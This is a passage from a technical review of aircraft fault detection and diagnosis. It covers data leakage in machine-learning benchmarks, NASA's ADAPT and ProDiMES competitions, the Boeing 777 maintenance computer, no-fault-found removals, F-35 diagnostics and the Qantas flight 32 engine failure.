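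Leakage happens when training gives a program information about the test data that it would not have in service. The program can then score well by recognising data it has already processed. Researchers using C-MAPSS, for example, often divide an engine's history into overlapping windows. If each window covers 30 flights and starts one flight after the previous window, neighbouring windows share 29. Splitting the windows at random would give almost every test window a near-copy in the training data. The liquid latent state study avoided this by assigning whole engines to training, validation or testing.

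NGAFID has a similar problem because it includes up to five flights before each repair and up to five after. If a repair has five earlier flights and a random split puts 80% of all flights in training, each of the five that lands in the test set has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one of the other four in training. All five are flights of the same aircraft within a short period, often in similar weather.

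This affects fault naming more than fault detection. All the flights before one repair have the same fault label, so a classifier could name the fault by recognising the aircraft alone. That is not enough to detect a fault, because the same aircraft also made the flights after the repair, but the weather on a particular day might reveal whether a flight came before or after it. Yang and Desell removed aircraft serial numbers and flight dates to protect privacy, so users of the public data cannot use them to keep related flights together.

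Data leakage may also affect Yang and Desell's test of early detection. For leaking intake gaskets, one model flagged flights several days or several flights before the repair about as often as it flagged the last flight before it. They took this as a sign that the model could predict failures. The gasket may have been leaking on all of those flights, but the model could also have been recognising something else they had in common.

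Researchers can prevent leakage by holding out every flight from certain aircraft. They can also hold out an operator to test whether a program would work elsewhere, since the operator's pilots, routes and record-keeping will differ. A classifier cannot name a fault that was missing from its labels, but it might still report that something is wrong, and researchers can test this by holding out a type of fault.

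### Four recent studies

Four studies from 2026 report accuracies between 63% and 97% on very different tests. *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier for Cessna flights. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger screening and diagnosis system built by several of the same researchers. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues, 2026) examines damaged propellers on a six-rotor drone as a test case for aircraft that take off vertically. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (Guzman, Babiceanu and Peköz, 2026) uses a simulation of an airliner's electrical supply.

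| Study | Data | Split | Main result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 11,446 real flights, 19 faults | 80% training, 20% test, by flight | 82% for detection, 77% for naming the fault | Data-centre graphics processor |
| Chen and colleagues | 28,935 real flights, 36 faults | Five-fold, by flight | 63% for both tasks together | Personal computer |
| Sarker and colleagues | Real drone flights, 24 kinds of damage | 80% training, 20% test, by overlapping window | 96% with all six rotors correct | No onboard test reported |
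| Guzman and colleagues | 73,500 simulated or synthetic records, 21 classes | 70% training, 10% validation, 20% test, by record | 97% in software, 96% on a chip | Development board |

No study in the table ran its program on flight-grade hardware. None reported a test on types of fault, aircraft or operators that were absent from the training data.

#### The lightweight classifier

Wei and colleagues wanted a program that could run on a small computer between flights. Their design uses one network to detect a fault and another to identify which fault it is. They started from InceptionTime, an established classifier that applies filters of three lengths and has a separate branch that picks out local peaks. Keeping only the shortest filters and the peak branch reduced the identification network from 2.16 million parameters to 0.64 million. Processing time per flight on an ordinary processor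 fell from 52 milliseconds to 6. Accuracy at identifying faults fell from 80% to 77%, compared with 75% for a plain convolutional network.

In detection, their network classified 81.9% of about 2,290 test flights correctly, against 79.8% for InceptionTime, a difference of roughly 48 flights. The network caught 83% of the flights before repairs, with a precision of 80%. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 19%. Half the test flights came before a repair, but if only one in 100 did, precision would fall to about 4%.

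Wei and colleagues did not test the two networks together. If the two networks' errors were independent, the program would both detect and correctly name the fault on about 64% of flights before repairs. The researchers also compared several versions of the naming network on the same 1,026 test flights used to report its accuracy, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.

The sensors that most influenced the network raise further doubts. Standby battery voltage was the only sensor that all four methods of analysis identified as influential for loose or missing screws in the baffles, the metal sheets that direct cooling air around the engine. Battery current was the most influential sensor for leaking rocker covers. Wei and colleagues argued that the electrical readings reflect the load on the engine. But these readings could also differ from one aircraft to another,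 which would help a network that had trained on flights by the same aircraft. Testing the network on aircraft it had not trained on would help show which explanation is right.

#### The two-stage design

Chen and colleagues used the whole data set, including faults with fewer than 20 flights. Their screening network compares distant parts of a flight, because a temperature may be abnormal only given what the pilot did earlier. A second network identifies the fault using short filters, so changes elsewhere in the flight do not obscure a local symptom. They trained this second network only on flights before repairs.

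Separate tests supported using different networks to detect and identify faults. The screening network detected faults with 77% accuracy, the best of the four networks, but identified the type of only 38% of them. The network with short filters identified 60% but was worse at detection.

The combined system was slightly less accurate than a single network that compared nearby parts of the flight, scoring 62.9% against 64.2%. But it had a higher macro F1, at 41% against 38% for the single network and 36% for InceptionTime. Macro F1 combines precision with the share of faults caught, and gives rare faults the same weight as common ones. The combined system also scored best on a measure that penalises a missed fault 2.5 times as heavily as a false alarm.

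Chen and colleagues think that such systems are close to the limit of what this data set allows. The faults that a screening network missed resembled healthy flights almost as closely as healthy flights resembled each other. The network that named faults caught fewer than 40% of those with under 30 examples. They blamed the small number of examples, unreliable labels and the aircraft's basic sensors. Their detection accuracy is close to the 76% that Yang and Desell reported on the smaller benchmark in 2022. This fits their explanation, although a better method could still prove them wrong.

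#### The damaged drone

Sarker and colleagues cut 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% off the propeller blades of one rotor at a time on a six-rotor drone. Their network estimated the damage to each rotor from ten seconds of data on the drone's position, movement and rotor speeds. An estimate counted as correct if it was within one percentage point. Accuracy was above 99% for each rotor, but always answering "intact" would be right about 83% of the time if each kind of damage had the same amount of data, because each rotor was intact in 20 of the 24 combinations of rotor and cut size. The network scored 96.4% on the harder test of getting all six rotors right at once.

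The random split probably inflated this result too. Sarker and colleagues divided the recordings into overlapping windows of 100 readings before splitting them. In the simulation they used to develop the network, the window moved one reading at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 99 readings. If they did the same with the real flights, most test windows had near-copies in the training set. The inputs also included position, so the network could have learned to associate a flight path with a particular damaged rotor. Reserving entire flights for testing would have prevented both problems.

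The researchers reported no results for other methods on the same data. They flew in calm wind and noted that the network still needed testing on unfamiliar faults, such as a blade with 30% missing. A simpler check would be to train the network on blades with 5%, 10% and 20% missing, then test it on one with 15% missing.

#### The electrical system

Guzman and colleagues built a simulation inspired by the Boeing 787, whose electrical system powers many devices that run on compressed air or hydraulics in other aircraft. The simulated data fall into 21 classes, including normal operation, nine short or open circuits, and disturbances such as a brief drop in voltage. The simulation produced 100 records of each class. The researchers expanded these to 3,500 by adding noise, stretching the signals and generating synthetic records with a neural network.

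Researchers compared 12 networks, whose accuracy ranged from 94.6% to 97.3%. They chose one that scored 96.9% with only 175,685 adjustable parameters and put it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. Using less precise arithmetic to fit the network on the chip reduced its accuracy to 95.9%. The chip classified a record in 6.9 milliseconds on average, but a desktop computer first had to convert the signals into a form the network could use. The network took up 94% of the chip's general-purpose logic, which left little room to add that conversion.

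Guzman and colleagues expanded the data before splitting it, so versions of the same simulated signal could appear in both the training and test sets. Each original record had about 30 altered versions, so almost every altered record in the test set would have had other versions of the same original in the training set. They acknowledged that this can make scores too optimistic. They plan to keep related signals in the same set in future and to test the network on a physical electrical system.

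The choice of measurements may also have made the test easier. The simulated sensor was placed at whichever component had the fault, while the disturbances were measured at the main power supply. Most records showed voltage, but three classes used current. A network could therefore narrow down the fault by recognising where a signal came from. In flight, a monitor would receive signals from every sensor and would not know in advance which one to examine.

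Even on this favourable test, the network mislabelled 8.3% of normal records. Each record lasts about 0.03 seconds, so a monitor that classified them continuously would make nearly three such errors a second.

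## Direct comparisons of engineering models and learned methods

Researchers can tell whether a learned detector outperforms an engineering model only by testing both on the same faults. NASA has run two main sets of such tests, one on an electrical power system in a laboratory and one on simulated jet engines. Neither approach was consistently better. In the most closely matched comparison, a neural network and a physical model identified engine faults almost equally well.

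### Consistency-based diagnosis

Many programs in the electrical tests used consistency-based diagnosis, in which engineers describe how each healthy component behaves and how the components connect. When the readings contradict this description, the program searches for sets of components whose failure would remove the contradiction.

Suppose a battery feeds two lamps through a relay. The relay is closed, but both lamps are dark. Because lamp 1 is dark, the battery, the relay and lamp 1 cannot all be healthy. Researchers call such a set a conflict. The battery, the relay and lamp 2 form a second conflict. An explanation must include at least one component from each conflict. A fault in either the battery or the relay would therefore explain both dark lamps. Faults in both lamps would too, but a fault in only one lamp would not.

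Each of the four components may be healthy or failed, which gives 16 combinations, and 13 of them could explain the dark lamps. Most of these include more failures than necessary, such as the battery and lamp 1. The program keeps only the minimal explanations, which no longer work if any failure is removed. That leaves the battery, the relay, or both lamps.

An explanation with more failed components can be more likely than one with fewer. If each lamp had a 1% chance of having failed and the battery a 0.001% chance, two failed lamps would be ten times as likely as a failed battery. A normal voltage reading between the battery and the relay would rule out the battery, unless the voltage sensor had failed too.

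This method does not need a list of the ways a relay can fail, so it can identify a relay that failed in an unforeseen way. Draphys could do this too, but it would not have proposed that both lamps had failed, because it did not combine independent faults. However, a program that models only healthy behaviour may produce absurd explanations. If lamp 1 were lit and lamp 2 dark, one minimal explanation would be that the battery and lamp 1 had both failed, leaving lamp 1 glowing without power. Engineers can prevent this by adding failure modes to the model, such as a rule that a failed lamp stays dark.

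### The ADAPT competitions

*First International Diagnosis Competition* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) reported tests on ADAPT, an electrical power system at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its batteries supply lamps, fans and pumps through relays, circuit breakers, and inverters that convert direct current to alternating current. The organisers gave entrants a description of the system, a list of possible faults and sample recordings. They then ran the entrants' programs on new recordings.

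The easier task, ADAPT-Lite, used 37 components between one battery and one load. Nothing was switched on or off during a recording, and 32 of the 62 recordings contained a single fault. The full system had 173 components, and its relays opened and closed during the test. Of its 120 recordings, 40 were healthy, 40 contained one fault and 40 contained two or three. The faults included stuck relays, failed inverters, blocked pumps, dead lamps, and sensors that froze or were off by a fixed amount. All the faults began suddenly and lasted until the recording ended.

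Nine programs attempted ADAPT-Lite and six attempted the full system. Most relied on an engineering model. ProADAPT used a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to link each component's health to the likely sensor readings. Ricks and Mengshoel converted the network into an arithmetic circuit in advance so that it would run quickly (*The ProADAPT System in the 2009 Diagnostic Challenge Competition*, 2009). Only one entrant, Fault Buster, used a neural network to identify faults.

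The table shows the results on the full system, with counts calculated from the published rates. A false alarm is a fault reported in a healthy recording or before the real fault began. A naming error is counted for each component whose state the program got wrong. The recordings contained 130 faults, so a program that never gave a diagnosis would make 130 naming errors.

| Program | Approach | False alarms (120 recordings) | Missed faults (80 faulty recordings) | Naming errors | Mean time to detect |
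|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProADAPT | Bayesian network | 3 | 11 | 76 | 6 s |
| StanfordDA | Circuit equations | 14 | 4 | 111 | 4 s |
| HyDE | Consistency-based | 0 | 24 | 122 | 18 s |
| Wizards of Oz | Consistency-based | 24 | 7 | 159 | 31 s |
| RODON | Consistency-based | 26 | 7 | 84 | 3 s |
| Fault Buster | Statistics and neural network | 57 | 12 | 130 | 14 s |

ProADAPT had the highest overall score on both tasks. The organisers named RODON the official winner because the ProADAPT and StanfordDA teams had already done funded work on ADAPT.

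Fault Buster's diagnoses did not match the names in the organisers' fault list, so they counted as empty, which gave it exactly 130 naming errors. Its naming score is therefore not a fair test of learned diagnosis, but the mismatch does not account for its 57 false alarms. Wizards of Oz made more naming errors than it would have made by giving no diagnosis.

On ADAPT-Lite, ProADAPT made one false alarm and missed one fault. A much simpler program, RacerX, raised an alarm whenever a reading changed by more than a set percentage. It was right on 55 of the 62 recordings, better than six of the other eight programs, and took 0.13 seconds on average to detect a fault. It did well because any lasting change in ADAPT-Lite was a fault. RulesRule had a mistake in its hand-written rules and raised false alarms on 47 recordings.

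In *Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed*, Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues examined which recordings had caused diagnostic errors. In one ADAPT-Lite recording, a voltage sensor froze at a normal value, and only ProADAPT detected the fault. In a healthy recording, a brief spike in a current reading caused false alarms in seven of the nine programs. On the full system, a relay's position sensor could still show "closed" 51 milliseconds after the command to open. This delay was normal and appeared in the sample data, but programs that did not allow for it reported a fault.

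Design choices could matter as much as the underlying method. Two people built separate ADAPT-Lite entries with the same diagnostic engine, HyDE. One entry waited for the readings to settle. It raised no false alarms, but it missed 15 of the 32 faults and took 13 seconds on average to detect the others. The other entry responded almost at once and missed only two faults, but it raised seven false alarms.

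Teams also designed their programs around the scoring. According to Bunus (2010), RODON's team expected to lose points for memory use and processing time, so it concentrated on detection accuracy, detection time and naming errors.

Later competitions tested whether a diagnosis would lead to a good decision. DXC'10's *Industrial Track Diagnostic Problem Descriptions* (2010) set the problems on unmanned aircraft and required programs to recommend whether to abort the mission. NASA's (2011) results for the next competition show that detection accuracy alone is not enough to judge a program. Two of the three entries, QED and Antigen, both had a detection accuracy of 98.7%, but the scoring gave QED a cost of 50 and Antigen 350.

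### The ProDiMES engine benchmark

The ADAPT competitions mostly compared engineering models with one another. ProDiMES, which NASA released in 2009, was a better test of learned methods. It simulates a fleet of airliner engines using a version of C-MAPSS, and produces one set of readings at take-off and one at cruise for each flight. It can introduce 18 types of fault: five in the fan, compressors and turbines, two in actuators, and 11 in sensors. Some faults appear at full size between one flight and the next, while others grow over several flights.

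For a blind test, NASA supplied data from 50 flights of each of about 10,000 engines and withheld the correct diagnoses. Entrants could raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 flights, so they could not detect more faults simply by lowering their thresholds without limit. NASA scored only the first 10 flights with a sudden fault and the first 15 with a growing one, so a program that took five flights to detect a fault missed a large share of them.

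*Aircraft Engine Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Borguet and colleagues, 2013) compares four methods. Two use the same detector and differ only in how they identify the fault. The first, weighted least squares, starts from the pattern of changes that each fault causes in seven readings. Engineers calculate these patterns from the simulation. For each fault, the program finds the size that best matches the observed changes, and it then chooses the fault that leaves the least change unexplained.

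Suppose there are only two readings, both equally reliable. One unit of fault A raises temperature by 2 and pressure by 1, while one unit of fault B raises temperature by 1 and lowers pressure by 1. The observed changes are 4.1 in temperature and 1.9 in pressure. The best size for fault A is

(2 × 4.1 + 1 × 1.9) / (2² + 1²) = 2.02

This predicts changes of 4.04 and 2.02, leaving squared errors that add up to 0.018. The best size for fault B is 1.1, which leaves squared errors totaling 18, so the program chooses fault A. The full method gives less weight to noisy readings. It also assumes a single fault, because seven readings are not enough to calculate the sizes of 18 faults at once.

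The second method used a neural network trained on 100 simulated examples of each fault. It correctly named the fault on 43.7% of faulty flights, compared with 43.4% for least squares. The detector that both methods shared caught only 44.7% of those flights, so when a fault was detected, the network named it correctly about 98% of the time and least squares about 97%. The network had two advantages that made little difference. It could learn nonlinear effects, which Simon and colleagues had expected to help, and it could learn that faults in the fan, compressors and turbines never improve performance, which least squares did not take into account.

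Both methods used unusually good information, because the least-squares patterns and the network's training examples came from the same simulation as the test data. An airline has no perfect model of its engines and is unlikely to have 100 labelled examples of every fault.

*Evaluation of Aircraft Engine Diagnostic Methods Through ProDiMES* (Koskoletos, Aretakis and colleagues, 2018) also used the same detector for several methods. For faults in the fan, compressors and turbines, two learned methods correctly named the fault in 61.8% and 61.5% of faulty flights. Three methods that adjusted an engine model to fit the readings scored between 53.8% and 60.1%. The learned methods had a small lead over the best model-based method, but they were again trained on data from the simulation used in the test.

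*Aircraft Engine Gas-Path Monitoring and Diagnostics Framework* (2021) describes a learned method that improved on the earlier blind-test results. It uses one classifier to detect and name faults, with "healthy" as one of the labels. When the two most likely labels have similar scores, the method instead uses a slower classifier that is less sensitive to noise.

The table shows the blind-test results. The 2021 percentages and delay are approximate because they follow from published differences between methods.

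| Method | Type | Faulty flights detected | Detected and named correctly | Detected but named wrongly | Mean delay, in flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 2013 | Model | 44.7% | 43.4% | 1.4% | 4.9 |
| Neural network, 2013 | Learned | 44.7% | 43.7% | 1.0% | 4.9 |
| University of Liège, 2013 | Model | 50.9% | 46.7% | 4.2% | 4.0 |
| Wright State University, 2013 | Model | 51.9% | 45.2% | 6.8% | 4.2 |
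| Neural network, 2018 | Learned | 48.5% | 45.2% | 3.3% | 4.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, 2018 | Learned | 48.5% | 46.1% | 2.4% | 4.7 |
| Neural network and engine model, 2018 | Hybrid | 48.5% | 45.0% | 3.5% | 4.7 |
| Two learned classifiers, 2021 | Learned | 56% | 55% | 0.3% | 3.3 |

The 2021 method still missed about 44% of the faulty flights in the scored period. Nearly one scored flight in five had a fault. If only one flight in 10,000 had a fault, one false alarm per 1,000 healthy flights would reduce the method's precision to about 5%.

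### How faults, data and tuning affect the scores

Some faults were hard for every method because they looked like other faults or like ordinary noise. Faults in the low-pressure compressor resembled faults in a nearby bleed valve, and a worn fan could look like a fan speed sensor that read too high. In the 2021 test, three sensor faults were the hardest to detect, and the classifiers incorrectly labeled more than 80% of the flights with these faults as healthy.

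The Liège and Wright State teams had written extra checks for two of those sensors, which measured air pressure at the engine inlet and outside the aircraft. One of Wright State's checks used the pressures to calculate the aircraft's Mach number and compared it with the average from the first ten flights. Both teams' programs were much better at diagnosing faults in the outside pressure sensor than the two 2013 methods without such checks. For these faults, a little engineering knowledge mattered more than whether the main method was learned.

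On one set of test data in the 2021 study, a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, beat the new method by 1.1 percentage points. Smoothing the readings over successive flights raised accuracy by about six points on average, and the new method then led by 1.3 points. A gap of one or two points between published methods may therefore come from how researchers prepared the data.

The main advantage of engineering models is that they can cover faults nobody has seen, and neither benchmark tested this. ADAPT's entrants had a list of the possible faults, and ProDiMES users could simulate all 18 of its faults. A mechanic can also check the reasoning of a consistency-based program by looking at which readings conflict with the assumption that certain components are healthy.

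Engineering models can also handle combinations of faults. The full ADAPT system's 173 components form 14,878 possible pairs. A classifier that treated each pair as a separate label would need examples of every pair, even if each component could fail in only one way.

Learned methods can avoid the work of building a detailed model. Kurtoglu and colleagues did not measure this work, so the ADAPT scores leave out one of the largest drawbacks of engineering models. A learned method can also combine several changes that are each too small to cross a threshold, which may help explain the 2021 method's higher detection rate. But its training faults came from an engineering simulation. Without that simulation, its developers would have needed recordings of real faults.

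### Combining physics with learning

A hybrid method uses a physical model to help a learned one. The physical model can predict healthy readings, so that the learned method works on residuals, or it can simulate faults for training. It can also supply constraints, for example when developers penalise a network during training for predictions that break a known physical law.

The 2018 hybrid in the ProDiMES table used a neural network to decide whether a fault was in a sensor, an actuator or another part of the engine. If it was in another part, an engine model identified which one. The hybrid was slightly less accurate than the network alone, but it could also estimate the size of the fault, which might help a mechanic decide how soon to act.

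Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, combined a flight simulation of a Cessna 172, neural networks, and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each component can fail and what would follow. The researchers used this analysis to simulate 19 engine faults, several of which also appear in the real Cessna maintenance records. They simulated the faults by changing the physical cause rather than simply adding an error to a sensor reading. For instance, a poorly working oil cooler made the oil hotter and therefore thinner, which lowered its pressure.

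The researchers simulated 80 flights for each fault and 80 healthy flights, then used 480 of the 1,600 flights for testing. They calculated residuals at two levels of detail. For the more detailed version, they reran the simulation under the same conditions without the fault and subtracted the results. For the faster version, they used a neural network trained on healthy simulated flights to predict the next readings.

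The table compares four inputs to the same type of classifier. The two sets of residuals came with the raw readings.

| Input | Macro F1 | Time per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between successive readings | 72.6% | 0.006 s |
| Raw readings | 91.4% | 0.004 s |
| Residuals from the neural network | 95.5% | 0.44 s |
| Residuals from the second simulation | 96.1% | 1.9 s |

Using residuals instead of raw readings improved the score by four to five points, and the choice of classifier made about as much difference. Wei and colleagues concluded that the quality of the residuals mattered about five times as much as the choice of classifier, but they based this on comparing the best residuals with changes between successive readings, which were a very poor input.

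A better classifier also reduced the benefit of using residuals. With the best classifier for each input, the score was 96.7% for residuals from the second simulation and 95.1% for raw readings. The difference in accuracy was about seven of the 480 test flights. The classifier that worked best on raw readings did slightly worse when it also received the neural network's residuals.

The second simulation repeated the same random sensor noise, which would be impossible with a real aircraft, so subtracting its output left exactly zero for a healthy engine. The classifier's score rose to 99% when it received only these residuals. Both ways of preparing residuals also used the time the fault began, which would not be available to a monitor in flight.

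How much the failure analysis improved diagnosis is less clear, because Wei and colleagues reported no comparison with training on simpler simulated faults. They did test its effect on reports that a large language model wrote from the classifier's answer and the residuals. Adding the failure analysis raised the share of expected cause-and-effect steps in the reports from 34% to 71% and reduced the rate of unsupported statements, which mostly cited sensors outside the evidence, from 15% to 12%. A fixed template did better on both measures, with 95% and 5%. Wei and colleagues argued that, unlike the template, the language model could explain links between systems and the absence of expected symptoms.

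The study supports using physics to prepare data for a learned method, but it does not change the overall comparison. It did not test a purely model-based diagnosis or any fault missing from the training data. All its flights were simulated and in cruise, so its scores are not directly comparable with the lightweight classifier's 77% at naming faults on real Cessna flights, which have uncertain labels, changing weather and differences between aircraft. The researchers plan to calibrate their simulation with real flight data.

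## Onboard fault reporting in service on airliners and fighters

Researchers knew every fault in the benchmark tests because they had planted it. Airlines and air forces learn what was wrong with an aircraft only if a mechanic or investigator finds it. Their records therefore show less exactly how well diagnosis works, but they cover the software that crews and mechanics use.

Early digital aircraft gave mechanics little help in finding faults. According to the trade magazine Aircraft Commerce, built-in tests displayed messages on the front of each electronic box, and the information disappeared if nobody read it in time. The Boeing 757 and 767 were among the first Boeing aircraft with a central display for such messages. But one failure can disturb many boxes and fill the display with messages about equipment that works, so a central maintenance computer also has to find the messages' common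 cause.

### The Boeing 777's fault model

The Boeing 777 introduced a central maintenance computer that relies on an engineering model. Felke (2009), in *Knowledge Management for Maintenance of Complex Systems*, described Honeywell's experience of building it and listed the problems with earlier systems. Many messages were false or misleading, and pilots' observations often did not match the work mechanics had to do. Short power interruptions also caused problems. Engineers could not update the rules as fast as the aircraft changed, or easily tell what else a new rule would affect.

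In the older approach, an expert had to name the faulty box for thousands of combinations of symptoms. For the 777, each supplier described only its own equipment: how it could fail, which symptoms its tests would report, and how a bad input would affect its outputs. Boeing combined these descriptions with a model of how the boxes connect. A Honeywell program then calculated how each failure would spread and stored the results in a table for the onboard computer. Draphys also followed connections between components, but it searched for explanations during the flight.

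The maintenance computer collects symptoms throughout the flight. It identifies a likely cause, matches it to the alerts the pilots saw and shows mechanics what to repair. Ramohalli's paper on the system describes a separate function that records readings under preset conditions so that engineers can study long-term trends.

### One power-supply fault, step by step

The fault in this example is invented, but the steps come from Felke's list of the maintenance computer's functions. A power supply that feeds a brake controller, a fuel gauge computer and a cabin pressure controller fails in cruise, and all three stop sending data. Two other computers that use data from all three each report three missing inputs, and the power supply's own test reports low output. The maintenance computer now has seven messages, and the pilots have three alerts.

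1. The computer discards known nuisance messages and any that its model treats as invalid in the current conditions, such as messages that boxes send while the crew are starting the engines. All seven messages pass this check.
2. It waits for a set time, because related messages arrive at different moments and a short dip in power may correct itself.
3. It looks up how failures spread. The table links the power supply to the three silent boxes, and those boxes to the six missing inputs. The computer therefore suppresses the six messages as knock-on effects.
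4. It merges any remaining messages that describe the same fault. Here only the low-output message is left.
5. It links that message to the pilots' three alerts. A mechanic who looks up the brake alert is sent to the power supply and can leave the brake controller alone.

A broken wire at the supply's output would silence the same three boxes. If the supply's own test showed normal output, the wire would be the better explanation, but a faulty test could cause the computer to report the wrong part.

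Suppression can also hide a second fault. If the brake controller had failed independently just before the power did, its missing data would look like another effect of the power loss. Honeywell's model groups symptoms around a primary symptom to separate simultaneous failures, but a unit without power cannot report its own fault. The mechanic might discover the second fault only after replacing the power supply.

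### Choosing between possible causes

When several causes fit the symptoms, a program can rank them by how often each has produced those symptoms before. Felke gave an example with five causes and 665 past faults. The program starts with the number of past faults from each cause. For each symptom that is present, it lowers a cause's count to the number of that cause's faults that showed the symptom, unless the count is already lower. For each symptom that is absent, it subtracts the number of that cause's faults that showed the symptom. A cause's likelihood is its share of the remaining total.

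| Evidence so far | Cause 1 | Cause 2 | Cause 3 | Cause 4 | Cause 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past faults on record | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Symptom 1 present | 75% | 15% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Symptom 2 also absent | 83% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Symptom 3 also present | 0% | 0% | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| Symptom 4 also present | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Two pieces of evidence beyond the first symptom rule out cause 1, so a mechanic who acted on that symptom alone would replace the wrong part.

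The calculation is approximate. Of the 50 faults from cause 3, 20 showed symptom 2 and 15 showed symptom 3, and the program assumes that none showed both. If all 15 faults with symptom 3 also showed symptom 2, cause 3 would never have produced the observed combination, and its likelihood should be zero instead of 71%. A complete list of past faults and their symptoms would avoid this error but would be much larger. Felke described Honeywell's fault model as a compressed version of such a list, structured to prevent distortion.

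### What is known of its accuracy and cost

Felke gave no measured accuracy for the 777's computer, but explained why accuracy is hard to define. Suppose a program gives a dead battery a likelihood of 50%, faulty wiring 30% and a faulty controller 20%. If the mechanic finds a wiring fault, the program was not necessarily wrong. One test is whether dead batteries make up about half of all faults that produce the same evidence. Engineers can estimate this from simulated faults before the aircraft enters service. Another test is how often each recommended repair cures the problem. That is closer to what an airline wants, but replacing a working box can cure a fault by accident if the mechanic reseats a loose connector in the process.

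Felke gave no total cost either, but the model took a lot of work to build. About 100 suppliers had to describe their equipment, and engineers expected the chains of knock-on effects to contain hundreds of thousands of links. Honeywell abandoned two database designs, the first because it depended on technology that was immature in the early 1990s, and the second because it was too slow to change as requirements evolved. The final design was a desktop program that each supplier could run, which cut the time for some changes from many weeks to a few days. Tracking changes to the model had barely been a requirement at first, but it became a major part of the system.

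Reusing parts of the model saved some of this work, because aircraft carry several copies of important equipment and about 90% of the model's content was the same for each copy. By contrast, the diagnostic system on the older Boeing 747-400 took a lot of time and money to mature and could not be adapted to other aircraft, according to the patent *Distributed maintenance system based on causal networks*, whose inventors were promoting a different design.

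Separating the model from the software also makes updates easier. Honeywell (2011) explained that a developer can certify the software once and load the data for each aircraft separately. The data still need checking, because a wrong link in the table can produce a wrong diagnosis even if the software works correctly.

### Why removed equipment often tests as healthy

Airlines can also judge diagnosis indirectly by how often a workshop tests a removed unit and finds nothing wrong, a result recorded as "no fault found". According to a 1998 Boeing figure, about 40% of avionics removals ended this way.

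Wrong diagnoses cause some of these removals, but mechanics also remove units that they know may be healthy. They may have little time before the next departure, and replacing every suspect unit is quicker than finding the faulty one. A Honeywell executive said in Aviation Today's *Avoiding NFF* (2005) that some airlines sent in two or three components for a single pilot report. If a unit is under warranty, its manufacturer pays much of the cost.

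This practice alone could produce Boeing's figure. Suppose mechanics deal with 100 faults, each in a single unit. In 33 cases they remove only the faulty unit, and in 67 they also remove a healthy one. The workshop receives 167 units and finds nothing wrong with 67, or 40%. This could happen even if the maintenance computer narrowed every fault to one or two units and always included the faulty one.

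A unit can also pass the test and still be faulty. Aircraft IT MRO (2020) lists among the reasons incomplete workshop tests and the difficulty of recreating the conditions in which a component failed. A test bench might miss a fault like the F-15 trial's loose connectors, which opened only in hard turns. The magazine also describes "rogue units", which produce the same fault again soon after installation. An airline that treated every passed test as proof of a false alarm would overestimate its false alarm rate and could put faulty equipment back on an aircraft.

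The ARINC industry document *Guidelines for the Reduction of No Fault Found (NFF)* (2008) traces NFF to design, flight operations, work on the aircraft and work in the repair shop, so better diagnosis can solve only part of the problem. The document describes complete elimination as unrealistic.

### False alarms and missing records on the F-35

The F-35 fighter's diagnostic system runs partly on the aircraft and partly on the ground. According to DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's operational test office, servers at each squadron process aircraft data to identify faults and track the remaining life of critical parts, especially in the engine. The servers run a logistics system called ALIS, which the Pentagon is replacing with one called ODIN.

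In 2017, the F-35's onboard health management system was producing enough false alarms that the developers added a filter to ALIS. DOT&E's report for that fiscal year, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, did not yet include results from the filter. A filter can spare mechanics unnecessary work but may also remove genuine warnings, so testers would need to measure both effects.

Prognosis had problems too. In June 2017, Marine Corps units in Yuma, Arizona, suspended flying after finding that ALIS was not properly tracking the use of engine components. A year earlier, DOT&E had reported slow progress in checking the instructions that mechanics rely on to troubleshoot fault codes.

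One measure of false alarms is the average number of flight hours between them. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal year 2025, does not give this figure. The reliability measures in the 2024 report show how often equipment fails or needs replacing, but not how well the software identifies the cause. In fiscal 2022, the F-35A met two of its three reliability requirements, the F-35B met one and the F-35C met none.

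According to the 2025 report, pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them. DOT&E concluded that the reliability figures do not accurately reflect the problem. As in each of the previous three years, it recommended that the aircraft's health management system detect and record the resets.

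### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in the inner left engine of a Qantas Airbus A380, about four minutes after the aircraft left Singapore. According to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), fragments damaged about 650 wires in the left wing and under the fuselage. The damage affected the hydraulics, electrical supply, flight controls, brakes, fuel system and the controls of the other three engines.

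On QF32, the first message warned that the turbine in engine 2 was overheating, and many more followed. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* repeated reports of more than 50 warnings. The alerting system put the most urgent procedure first and interrupted it if a more urgent one came up. The crew decided the aircraft was controllable and had enough fuel, so they entered a holding pattern and worked through the messages. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes.

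Five pilots were in the cockpit because two check captains and a relief pilot were aboard. The captain and first officer handled the procedures while the others helped gather information. One went into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. The ATSB thought that two pilots alone would probably have responded similarly but might have taken longer.

The crew questioned an alert about the yellow hydraulic system, because the engines that power it are on the right wing and the visible damage was on the left. After checking the engine and hydraulic displays, they decided that the alerting system was probably working and followed its procedures. Airbus later told investigators that every message corresponded to a real condition on the aircraft.

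A program that grouped the messages under one cause might have resolved that doubt sooner. It would have needed something like Draphys's map of physical damage to link the engine to wiring under the fuselage, but no map could have shown which wires the fragments had cut. The damage also exceeded what engineers would have predicted using the model in the regulators' guidance on engine bursts.

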